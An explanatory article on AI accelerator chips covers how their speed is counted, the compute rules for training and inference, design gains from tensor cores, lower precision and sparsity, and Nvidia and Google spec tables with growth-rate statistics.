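# The growth of AI computing hardware and its application to cognitive work

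## What AI accelerators do and how their speed is counted

An AI accelerator is a computer chip specialised for the huge volumes of simple arithmetic needed to build and run neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. GPUs began as chips for drawing three-dimensional scenes. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to GPU programming, they opened to other uses in 2006, when the company released CUDA, a software platform that lets any program use the chips for arithmetic. The leading chatbots and image generators now run on accelerators, which companies install by the thousand in data centres.

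### Why neural networks come down to matrix multiplication

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list. Each output number is a weighted sum of the inputs, which means the layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The weights are the network's parameters, which training adjusts. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has six of them. Arranging the weights in a grid, with one column for each output, turns the whole layer into a single multiplication of a vector (the list of inputs) by a matrix (the grid of weights). Stacking many input lists into a second matrix turns this into a multiplication of one matrix by another.

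Real layers are much wider. Llama 3-70B, a language model whose parameters Meta has published, works with lists of 8,192 numbers, and a square grid of that width holds 67 million weights. Between multiplications, the network also rescales its numbers and applies simple nonlinear functions, without which the chain of layers would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix. These steps need very little arithmetic. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured the operations and running time involved in training a layer of BERT, an early Google language model, on Nvidia's V100 chips. Matrix multiplication accounted for 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time, because the other steps fetch many numbers from memory and do little arithmetic on each.

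This work suits a special chip because the sums do not depend on one another. The chip can start the second output before finishing the first, and the program never has to choose its next step based on the last result. An ordinary processor (a CPU) uses much of its silicon to handle work that does have these constraints. It runs a few tens of sequences of instructions at once, each as fast as possible, and according to Nvidia's guide, it devotes more of its transistors than a GPU does to holding data close at hand and controlling the flow of the program. A GPU runs thousands of sequences at once, each more slowly, and uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. It therefore finishes a task made up of millions of independent sums much sooner than a CPU.

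The basic unit of an AI accelerator is the multiply–accumulate unit, which performs one multiplication and one addition in each tick of the chip's clock (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Recent accelerators group these units into blocks that multiply small matrices whole. Nvidia calls these blocks tensor cores. Google built its chips, called TPUs, around the same idea from the start. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers from Google DeepMind, describes a TPU as basically a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory.

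A second reason for the good fit is that large matrix multiplications involve many operations for each number the chip fetches. Multiplying a list of 8,192 numbers by a square matrix of that width takes only about two operations per number fetched. Multiplying two such matrices together takes 1.1 trillion operations on about 200 million numbers, or some 5,500 operations per number. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains that as matrices grow, the arithmetic rises with the cube of their width and the data only with the square. Bigger multiplications therefore keep the arithmetic units busier, which the textbook gives as a large part of the reason engineers favour networks dominated by matrix multiplication.

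### Operations, precision and the small print

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. Much of the literature writes "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either, so readers have to infer the meaning from context. One multiply–accumulate counts as two FLOP. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives the speed of one Nvidia chip as both 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 1 × 10¹⁵ multiply–accumulates per second, so mixing the two conventions causes a factor-of-two error.

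Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits that the chip uses to store each number. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's throughput, according to a rule of thumb in *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware, data and money going into AI. Lower precision makes the values coarser. A 32-bit format can distinguish about four billion values, while an 8-bit format can distinguish only 256. Neural networks still work well with coarse values, so developers have moved from 32 bits towards 8 or even 4.

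Speed figures also depend on sparsity. Nvidia's recent chips can skip some multiplications by zero if at least two values in each consecutive group of four are zero, as Del Sozzo and colleagues explain. A network has that pattern only if someone has pruned it to fit. The dense figure is the chip's peak speed when it processes every number, including zeros, and the sparse figure is twice as high. Nvidia's specification for the H100, the chip released in 2022 that has become the field's usual standard of comparison, lists the sparse figures and marks them with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains the asterisk and tells users of the university's machines to halve the values.

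| Number format | Bits | Peak that Nvidia prints for the H100 SXM (trillion FLOP/s) | Dense peak (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 67 | 67 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1,979 (sparse) | 989 |
| FP8 | 8 | 3,958 (sparse) | 1,979 |

All of these numbers describe the same chip, and the largest is 59 times the smallest. The figure 1,979 appears twice, once as a sparse 16-bit speed and once as a dense 8-bit speed. Speed rises from FP32 to BF16 by far more than the rule of thumb's doubling, because the FP32 figure is for the chip's general-purpose units and the BF16 figure is for its tensor cores. A comparison of two chips is of little use unless both speeds are for the same precision and sparsity.

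Epoch AI fixes both in the H100-equivalent, the unit it uses to add up different makes of chip. A chip's rating in this unit is its peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8-bit formats because it understands that the major laboratories use them widely. It argues that another choice would seldom matter much, since halving the number of bits usually doubles peak speed. It also calls the unit an imperfect proxy. Two chips with the same rating on paper can perform differently in practice.

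### The cost of running and training a model

Training is fitting a model's parameters to data, and inference is running the fitted model, for instance to answer a question. For a language model, the natural unit of both is the token, a word or piece of a word averaging about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reports that its dataset of 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or 0.71 words per token.

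Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, because in the weighted sum the layer multiplies each weight by one input and adds the product to a running total. The toy layer with six weights needs 12 FLOP. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP per token, so one with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion.

Training costs three times as much per token, about 6*N*. First the model runs forwards and predicts the next token, at the usual cost of 2*N*. Then the training program compares the prediction with the token that really came next and works backwards through the layers to find how the error would change if each weight changed a little. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, has a compact derivation. At every layer the backward pass has to compute two things:

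- how the error depends on the layer's weights, which tells the program how to adjust them;
- how it depends on the layer's inputs, which the program needs because those inputs are the previous layer's outputs, and the calculation must carry on from there.

Each of these is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the forward one. Suppose that a layer turns *P* inputs into *M* outputs for each of *T* tokens. The forward multiplication costs 2*TPM*, and each of the two backward multiplications costs 2*TPM* again. Since *PM* is the number of weights, the sum is 6 FLOP per weight per token. Over a whole training run on *D* tokens the compute, *C*, is then

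*C* ≈ 6*ND*

An early statement of this rule appears in Kaplan and colleagues' paper on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute.

The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer, the standard design for language models, compares each token with the ones before it. That comparison has no weights of its own, so counting parameters misses it, and the computation it needs per token grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* puts the ratio of attention to all other computation at roughly the length of the text divided by eight times the width of the model. At a width of 8,192, attention adds about 6% for a text of 4,096 tokens and equals all the other computation at about 65,000 tokens. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of the systems that run language models, adds an attention term to both rules, while the *Beam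 Model Technical Report* (2026) omits it after estimating it at about 2% of the total for the model's main training. The simple rule is good enough for training on texts of ordinary length, but it can substantially undercount the computation for inference on very long documents.

Both rules need a more important correction for many recent models, which do not use all of their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer holds a set of alternative blocks of weights, and a small routing step sends each token through only a few of them. *N* then counts only the active parameters, those that a given token passes through. A model that stored 600 billion parameters but used 40 billion per token would need 80 billion FLOP per token, less than the 70-billion-parameter model above, despite being more than eight times its size.

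### How long a training run takes

No real job runs at a chip's peak speed. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a job achieves. The common version divides the arithmetic the model strictly requires by the arithmetic the chips could have done in the same time. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses this version, which it takes from Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model. Work that the chips repeat to save memory does not count, so a chip can be busier than its utilisation suggests. Slow memory, slow links between chips and software overhead lower utilisation.

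Meta trained Llama 3-70B, for example, on about 15 trillion tokens, so the compute was roughly 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 has a dense 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and at that speed a single chip would need 200 years. At 40% utilisation, 16,000 H100s deliver 16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and would finish in about 984,000 seconds, a little over 11 days. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* does the same calculation for the TPU v5p, an older Google chip with a bit less than half the H100's speed. One chip would take 435 years, and 8,960 chips at 40% utilisation would take 44 days.

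The 40% is the least certain number in the calculation. It fits the 38–43% that *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites for Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on H100s, but other runs have been well above or below that. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study that trained much smaller models on 128 H100s, measured 56%. It also reports 70% for the same run, dividing by the highest speed anyone had achieved on an H100 in matrix multiplication instead of the specified peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for its main training run on Nvidia's newer B300, or 18% if the slow stretches after restarts are included. The run in the example would take 8 days at 56% and 22 days at 21%. An estimate of training time based on a specification sheet can easily be wrong by a factor of two, even when the count of operations is sound.

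By these two rules, processing a token takes 2*N* operations and training on one takes 6*N*. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, running it has therefore used as much compute as training it did. For Llama 3-70B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion tokens.

### Two separate claims

People draw two conclusions from the growth of these numbers, and the two are easy to confuse. The first is that accelerators are becoming faster, cheaper per operation and more numerous at an unusual pace. Specifications, price lists and timed runs can confirm or refute this claim, which is measured in FLOP/s, dollars, watts and H100-equivalents.

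The second claim is that applying growing computing power to cognitive tasks is a new kind of step, different from the faster weather simulation, graphics and accounting that computers have provided for decades. Cognitive tasks here are those that produce a judgement, plan, text, program or design and that formerly only people could do. A count of operations cannot settle whether this claim is true. The formula 6*ND* gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP both for a model that learned to write working programs and for one of the same size trained on 15 trillion tokens of random characters. Either claim could be true without the other. Chips might keep improving quickly while the work they do changes nothing fundamental, or the change might be real and continue on hardware that had stopped getting faster.

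## How the chips became faster: the design record

For the first decades of computing, chips became faster mainly because their transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, became smaller. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the forecast to every two years. Moore's law is a manufacturing trend with no physical principle behind it, and it covers only how many transistors fit on a chip. Dennard scaling explains why chips with more transistors also had faster ones.

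In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens if a designer shrinks a transistor and lowers its voltage in the same proportion. A transistor's switching power is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* is the voltage and *f* is the number of times it switches per second. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 times its old size, the capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 times their old values, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, and its area also falls by about half. Each generation therefore offered twice as many transistors in the same area, each running 40% faster, for the same total power.

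This stopped in the mid-2000s. At low voltages, transistors leak too much current when off, so designers could no longer lower the voltage at every step. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged (0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 1) but fits twice as many into the same area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers held clock speeds at a few billion ticks per second and put several processor cores on each chip instead. Transistor counts kept rising, but only programs that could split their work into parallel parts gained much.

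Graphics chips already did work of that kind, because drawing an image means repeating a short calculation for millions of points. Del Sozzo and colleagues trace Nvidia's data-centre GPUs back to 2006, when the company replaced its separate circuits for each stage of drawing with a pool of identical cores that could run many kinds of program. In 2009, Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a GPU could train some neural networks up to 70 times faster than a CPU. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that labels photographs, for five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

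Those gaming cards had no circuits designed for neural networks. Most of the speed chips have gained since then comes from adding such circuits.

### Matrix units

Besides doing arithmetic, a processor spends energy fetching each instruction, decoding it and fetching the numbers it applies to. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk to chip engineers, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), put this overhead at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in an older manufacturing process, against 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit multiply–accumulate. Overhead is therefore about 95% of the energy that instruction uses. An instruction that works on four pairs of numbers uses 6 picojoules for arithmetic with the same overhead, and one that multiplies whole small matrices uses 110, which reduces the overhead to about a fifth of the total.

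Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017 with the V100 chip. Each tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, so the core does 128 FLOP in all, and it does them in one clock tick. The V100 has 640 tensor cores and runs at up to 1.53 billion ticks per second, and 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion gives the 125 trillion FLOP/s on its specification sheet.

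Google went further in the same direction with the TPU v2, also from 2017. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Google engineers Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), describes the chip's matrix unit as a systolic array, a grid of 128 × 128 multiply–accumulate cells. Usually, each cell in such an array holds one weight, and the inputs enter from one side and move one cell per clock tick. A cell multiplies each input by its weight, adds the product to a running sum from the cell above, and passes the new sum to the cell below. Finished weighted sums come out at the bottom, and no partial sums have to be written to memory and read back. Once the array is full, all 16,384 cells do a multiplication and an addition at every tick, for a total of 32,768 operations. The TPU v2 has two of these arrays and a peak of 46 trillion FLOP/s, which implies a clock of about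 700 million ticks per second, less than half the V100's.

Wider arrays do more calculations per input, because doubling the width quadruples the number of cells but only doubles the number of inputs the chip must feed in along the edge. Google's Ironwood chip of 2025 has 16-bit arrays 256 cells wide. Nvidia has also enlarged its tensor cores. Its latest GPU, Rubin, has 896 of them, only 40% more than the V100, but each does about 23 times as many 16-bit operations per second as each of the V100's. According to Nvidia, Rubin's tensor cores take in twice as much of each row and column per step as those of Blackwell, the previous generation, so a multiplication that needs four passes on Blackwell needs two on Rubin.

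The risk in building such specialised circuits is that the software may change. A chip takes two to three years to design and deploy, and sceptics warned Google that a chip fitted to the neural networks of its day would soon be out of date. The networks did change almost completely. Transformers, which were new in 2017, made up 74% of the work on Google's training TPUs in 2026, while one of the main older designs had nearly disappeared. But the new networks were still mostly matrix multiplication, and Jouppi and colleagues report that the TPU v2's block diagram still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood.

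### Fewer bits per number

Long multiplication shows why lower precision saves so much energy and circuit area. Multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes 16 single-digit products, while multiplying two one-digit numbers takes one. The work a circuit does grows in much the same way. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit whole-number multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, roughly a sixteenth as much, and the 8-bit circuit is about a twelfth of the size. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and reduce the traffic between memory and chip.

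The designer has to decide which bits to give up. A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, some store an exponent, which sets the scale, and the rest store a fraction, whose length sets the number of significant digits. The standard 16-bit format, FP16, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. It cannot represent anything above 65,504, and anything much below 0.00000006 becomes zero. This is a problem in training because many of the corrections to the weights are tiny.

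For the TPU v2, Google divided the 16 bits differently. Its BF16 format keeps the 8 exponent bits of the 32-bit standard and cuts the fraction to 7 bits. This gives it about the same range as the 32-bit format, up to roughly 3 × 10³⁸, but neighbouring values are as much as 0.8% apart, against 0.1% in FP16. Google had found that neural networks need range more than precision. They tolerate small rounding errors in individual weights fairly well, but a correction that rounds to zero is lost. The TPU multiplies in BF16 but keeps the running sums in 32 bits, which limits the accumulated rounding error. BF16 also needs smaller circuits, because the fractions have to go through long multiplication and its fraction is shorter. Counting the leading 1 that both formats leave implicit, BF16 needs 8 × 8 = 64 single-bit products and FP16 needs 11 × 11 = 121.

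At 4 bits there is hardly anything left to divide. The FP4 format has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one fraction bit, and the only sizes it can express are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Block scaling makes this usable. The chip handles the numbers in small blocks, and each block has a scale factor by which the hardware multiplies all its values. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version, a block is 16 numbers and the scale factor takes 8 bits, so the real cost is 4.5 bits per number. (NVFP4 also has one further scale factor for the whole matrix.)

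Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.024. With a scale factor of 0.004, it is stored as 6, the largest FP4 value. A weight of 0.012 becomes exactly 3. A weight of 0.0187 would be 4.675, but the nearest FP4 value is 4, so the chip treats it as 0.016, an error of 14%. Such errors are large, but some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel when the chip adds up thousands of products.

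The blocks have to be small because of outliers. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that in models above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, some of the numbers passing between layers are about a hundred times larger than the rest. Suppose a matrix with one scale factor contains an outlier of 2.4, while ordinary values are around 0.024. The scale factor has to be 0.4, and 0.024 divided by 0.4 is 0.06, which rounds to zero, so the ordinary values are lost. With blocks of 16, an outlier affects at most the 15 other values in its block.

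Dally presented an early test of the idea, a small experimental chip that gave each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor. Supporting the scale factors added 0.8% to the chip's energy use. At its most energy-efficient setting, it did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, with what Dally called negligible loss of accuracy on the language model BERT. He put the H100 at about 9 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. The comparison favors the test chip, which ran at very low voltage on matrices that were half zeros and lacked an H100's other functions, but the test does suggest that the scale factors themselves add almost no overhead.

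### Skipping multiplications by zero

Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros when two of every four values are zero, the pattern that the sparse speed figures are based on. The chip stores only the other two values in each group, with a short code for their positions, and uses the code to select the matching inputs. Until recently, someone first had to prune the model to fit this pattern.

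Rubin produces the pattern itself, while the model is running. In attention, for instance, many of the relevance scores for earlier tokens are close to zero, so Rubin can compress them into the two-in-four form before the next multiplication. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia said that the feature also works in the other parts of a transformer and that most models need no changes or retraining (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). It showed benchmark scores close to those of the full calculation, and a pair of near-identical generated portraits, which ServeTheHome called a single handpicked example. The saving could well be real, but so far the evidence about accuracy comes from Nvidia.

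### Larger packages, closer memory and faster links

A lithography machine prints a chip through a mask, one rectangle of the silicon wafer at a time, and the largest rectangle it can expose is about 26 by 33 millimetres. Nvidia's GPUs had nearly reached that size by 2017, so for Blackwell, in 2024, Nvidia put two dies (separately printed pieces of silicon) in one package, joined by a link of 10 terabytes per second. Software can treat Blackwell as a single GPU. Nvidia had sold boards with two GPU dies in the 2010s, but Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that a comparatively slow switch connected them. Rubin and Ironwood also have two compute dies each. This affects any comparison "per chip", because the newer chips contain twice as many dies.

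A chip that does more arithmetic needs more data. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and fetching a 32-bit number from ordinary memory uses 640, so keeping memory close to the processor saves energy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips beside the processor in the same package, close enough to use far more wires than a memory module elsewhere on the board. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD's MI450, report claims*, each stack under HBM4, the newest standard, has 2,048 data connections that each carry 8 billion bits per second. Together they carry just over 2 terabytes per second. Google's first TPU used ordinary memory, which limited its speed. Moving to HBM gave the TPU v2 thirty times the bandwidth.

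Rubin's memory also shows that specifications can change after launch. Nvidia announced a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second in January 2026. In September it lowered the figure on its product page to 19.2 without an announcement, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). It also cut the speed of the links between GPUs from 3.6 to 3 terabytes per second. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes the second cut to trouble keeping the electrical signal clean at the planned frequency.

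Those links exist because large models do not fit on one chip. Chips that share a matrix multiplication must exchange partial results at every layer, and a slow connection leaves them all idle. Nvidia's NVLink carried 160 gigabytes per second per GPU in 2016, so even the reduced figure for Rubin is 19 times as high. Switches let any of the rack's 72 GPUs exchange data directly with any other.

Google connects many more chips, each to fewer neighbours. An Ironwood pod contains 9,216 TPUs in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and each chip is linked only to the six next to it. These links together carry 600 gigabytes per second in each direction. (The comparable figure for Rubin is 1,500, half the figure Nvidia quotes, which adds the two directions together.) The pod consists of racks of 64 chips, connected by optical switches in which tiny mirrors redirect beams of light within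 milliseconds. If a rack fails, the switches route around it. Jobs often use 2,048 chips, and four jobs of that size take up 128 of the pod's 144 racks, leaving 16 as spares.

### Dally's account of a thousandfold gain

In a 2023 talk, Dally estimated how much each of these changes contributed over the decade from the K20X, an Nvidia GPU of 2012, to the H100. Peak inference speed rose from 3.94 trillion to about 4,000 trillion operations per second, a factor of roughly a thousand. Dally (2024) extended the estimate to the B200, a Blackwell GPU, in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*.

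| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions (matrix units and their forerunners) | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Die size | not listed | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Manufacturing accounts for a strikingly small share of the gains. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), Nvidia's own write-up of Dally's talk, contrasts this with the previous generation of engineers, who could more or less rely on physics to make each chip faster. The timing of the gains is consistent with manufacturing's small role. Among the seven GPUs in Dally's chart, the largest jump from one to the next, from 21 to 125 trillion operations per second, came with the V100 and its tensor cores.

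The split is less certain than the total. The Next Platform, a trade publication that covered the same talk, also attributed 2.5× to manufacturing but divided the remaining 400× into 4× for precision and 100× for architecture. Either figure for number formats is defensible, because going from 32 bits to 8 makes the numbers four times shorter and the multiplier about sixteen times smaller.

Dally's headings also overlap. The H100 has about 80 billion transistors and the K20X had about 7 billion, an elevenfold increase, but Dally credits manufacturing with only 2.5×. Some of the extra transistors went into the tensor cores, whose contribution he lists under instructions. Designers needed the additional transistors, so better design did not simply replace Moore's law, but they got far more out of them than a larger number of old-style cores would have given. Without the number formats and the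 sparsity, the thousandfold gain falls to 12.5 × 2.5, or about 31×.

### The record from the V100 to Rubin

The next table lists Nvidia's own peak speeds for the version of each chip with the fastest connections. The dense 16-bit column allows a fair comparison of the chips. The headline column gives the speed Nvidia promoted, in whichever format was fastest.

| Chip | Year | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Headline peak (trillion operations/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
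|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 125 (FP16) | 16 | 0.9 | 300 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 1,248 (8-bit, sparse) | 40 | 1.6 | 400 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 3,958 (FP8, sparse) | 80 | 3.35 | 700 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 20,000 (FP4, sparse) | 192 | 8 | 1,200 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 50,000 (FP4, sparse) | 288 | 19.2 | 2,300 (reported) |

Rubin's power rating comes from the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, which reported an increase from 1,800 watts. Nvidia's specification gives power only for a whole site, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 GPUs. That is 2,500 watts per GPU, including its share of the cooling, networking and CPUs. If the reported rating is right, the GPUs in such a site must usually run below it, and probably below their peak speed too.

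From the H100 to the B200, dense 16-bit speed rose by a factor of 2.5, but the B200 has two dies, so each die gained only about a quarter. From the B200 to Rubin, it rose by a factor of 1.6. The transistor count rose by the same factor, from 208 billion to 336 billion, according to Nvidia's launch post of January 2026, so Rubin's 16-bit speed per transistor is no higher than Blackwell's. Nvidia put the new transistors where neural networks can use them, and dense FP4 speed rose by a factor of 3.5. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but the 64-bit peak of Rubin's general-purpose units is 33 trillion FLOP/s, slightly less than the H100's 34 trillion. For 64-bit matrix multiplication, Rubin can reach 200 trillion by combining several low-precision passes.

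Google's series shows the same years from the side of the whole machine.

| TPU | Year | Dense 16-bit peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Chips per pod | Pod's 16-bit peak (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 2017 | 46 | 16 | 0.7 | 256 | 0.01 |
| v3 | 2018 | 123 | 32 | 0.9 | 1,024 | 0.13 |
| v4 | 2021 | 275 | 32 | 1.2 | 4,096 | 1.1 |
| v5p | 2023 | 459 | 96 | 2.8 | 8,960 | 4.1 |
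| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 192 | 7.3 | 9,216 | 21.3 |

Jouppi and colleagues report that speed rose about 100× per chip and 3,600× per pod over the eight years. Both figures compare Ironwood's 8-bit speed with the TPU v2's 16-bit speed, and the shorter format accounts for a factor of two in each. The rest of the pod's gain comes from having 36 times as many chips, each 50 times as fast at 16 bits. The pod's rated power grew 123-fold, so operations per watt improved by a factor of 29, or about 15 at equal precision. Memory bandwidth per chip grew only tenfold.

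In 2026 Google split its TPU line into the TPU 8t, for training, and the TPU 8i, for inference. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports that a pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips performs 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which Google calls nearly three times the previous generation's performance. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives the number format as FP4, at 12.6 PFLOP/s per chip (a PFLOP/s is a thousand trillion FLOP/s). The nearest figure for the previous generation, Ironwood, is 42.5 × 10¹⁸, but for FP8. If the TPU 8t runs FP8 at half its FP4 speed, as is usual, its pod is only about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood's at 8 bits. The TPU 8t's memory is larger than Ironwood's but about 11% slower, a choice that Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* attributes to cost and manufacturing yield. The TPU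 8i performs fewer operations per second than the TPU 8t but has faster memory.

Other companies have arrived at similar designs. AMD's flagship, the MI455X, has 432 gigabytes of HBM4 at 23.3 terabytes per second, which on paper beats Rubin in both capacity and bandwidth. Hardwareluxx doubts that this will lead many customers to switch, because Nvidia's software and networking are well established. Amazon's Trainium3, its first chip made in a 3-nanometre process, began shipping in December 2025, as Patel and Singh note. Amazon rates it at 2.5 PFLOP/s in FP8, a little above the H100. Huawei uses less advanced manufacturing, and its September 2025 roadmap listed the Ascend 950 chips at 1 PFLOP/s in FP8, about half the H100's speed.

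### 400 times faster, or 32

Between the V100 of 2017 and Rubin in 2026, Nvidia's headline figure went from 125 trillion to 50,000 trillion operations per second, a factor of 400. At 16 bits the increase is from 125 to 4,000, a factor of 32. The rest comes from changes in what counts as an operation:

32 (16-bit speed) × 8.75 (from 16 bits to 4) × 1.43 (sparsity) = 400

The last factor was in doubt for some months. Nvidia's launch post listed Rubin at 50 PFLOP/s for inference and 35 for training, both in NVFP4, but described the 50 only as "Transformer Engine compute", so it could be mistaken for a dense figure. Nvidia's current product page labels the 50 as sparse and the 35 as dense, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* also lists the 50 as "with sparsity". Sparsity adds only 43% to Rubin's peak, whereas it doubled the peak on earlier chips.

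The label also affects Nvidia's comparison with its own previous chip. The launch post advertises up to five times Blackwell's inference speed, based on 50 PFLOP/s against 10. But 10 is Blackwell's dense speed, and its sparse peak, the figure in Dally's slides, is 20. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell when both are measured dense and 2.5 times as fast when both are measured sparse.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to speed comparisons that mix precisions. They argue that a 4-bit operation does less than a 16-bit one, that the number of bits cannot keep falling, and that such mixing accounts for nearly half of the apparent pace of Huang's law, a popular name for Nvidia's rapid progress. This seems right as a description of the hardware, and 32× is the better measure of how much faster the chips became at a fixed task. But 32× is too strict as a measure of what users gained. If a model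 gives equally good answers in FP4, the lower precision doesn't matter to its owner, and the dense gain of 280× is closer to the truth for that job, while training runs that still need 16 bits gained 32×.

Better design accounts for only part of the 32-fold increase in 16-bit speed from the V100 to Rubin. Rubin has 16 times as many transistors as the V100, which had 21 billion, so 16-bit speed per transistor has only doubled in nine years. If the reported 2,300 watts is correct, Rubin also draws nearly eight times as much power, and its 16-bit speed per watt is about four times the V100's.

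The choice of precision now also affects how chips are counted. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on dense 8-bit speed, so one Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s. At 16 bits it would count as four. Halving the bits roughly doubles the H100's speed, but Rubin is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, so a total that includes many Rubins will depend heavily on the format used.

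## How fast the chips improve: the statistical studies

Over the nine years from the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose 32-fold, or 47% a year, and Nvidia's headline figure rose 400-fold, or 95% a year. Each of these rates depends on just two chips, so a different first or last chip would change it. Researchers get a more reliable rate by collecting the specifications of many chips and fitting a curve to them.

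Del Sozzo and colleagues did this for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They assumed that each quantity *Y* grows by a constant percentage a year, so that in year *t*

*Y* = *αe*^(*βt*)

Taking logarithms turns the exponential into a straight line, whose slope *β* can be estimated by ordinary regression. The annual growth rate is then *e*^*β* − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / *β*. For 16-bit speed, *β* is about 0.484, so speed grows 62% a year and doubles every 1.43 years. The study fitted each quantity twice, first to all the GPUs and then to a subset of 18, the fastest in each year. All speeds in the table are peaks for dense computation.

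| Quantity | Growth a year, all GPUs | Doubling time, all GPUs (years) | Growth over ten years | Doubling time, fastest GPUs (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 | 130× | 1.32 |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 | 63× | 1.5 |
| 64-bit speed | 20–40% | 2.05–3.79 | 6–29× | 2.0 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 | 8× | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 8× | 2.68 |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 | 4× | 3.39 |
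| Power | 5% | 15 | 1.6× | 8.45 |

The 64-bit row has a range because the study fitted GPUs with many 64-bit units separately from those with almost none.

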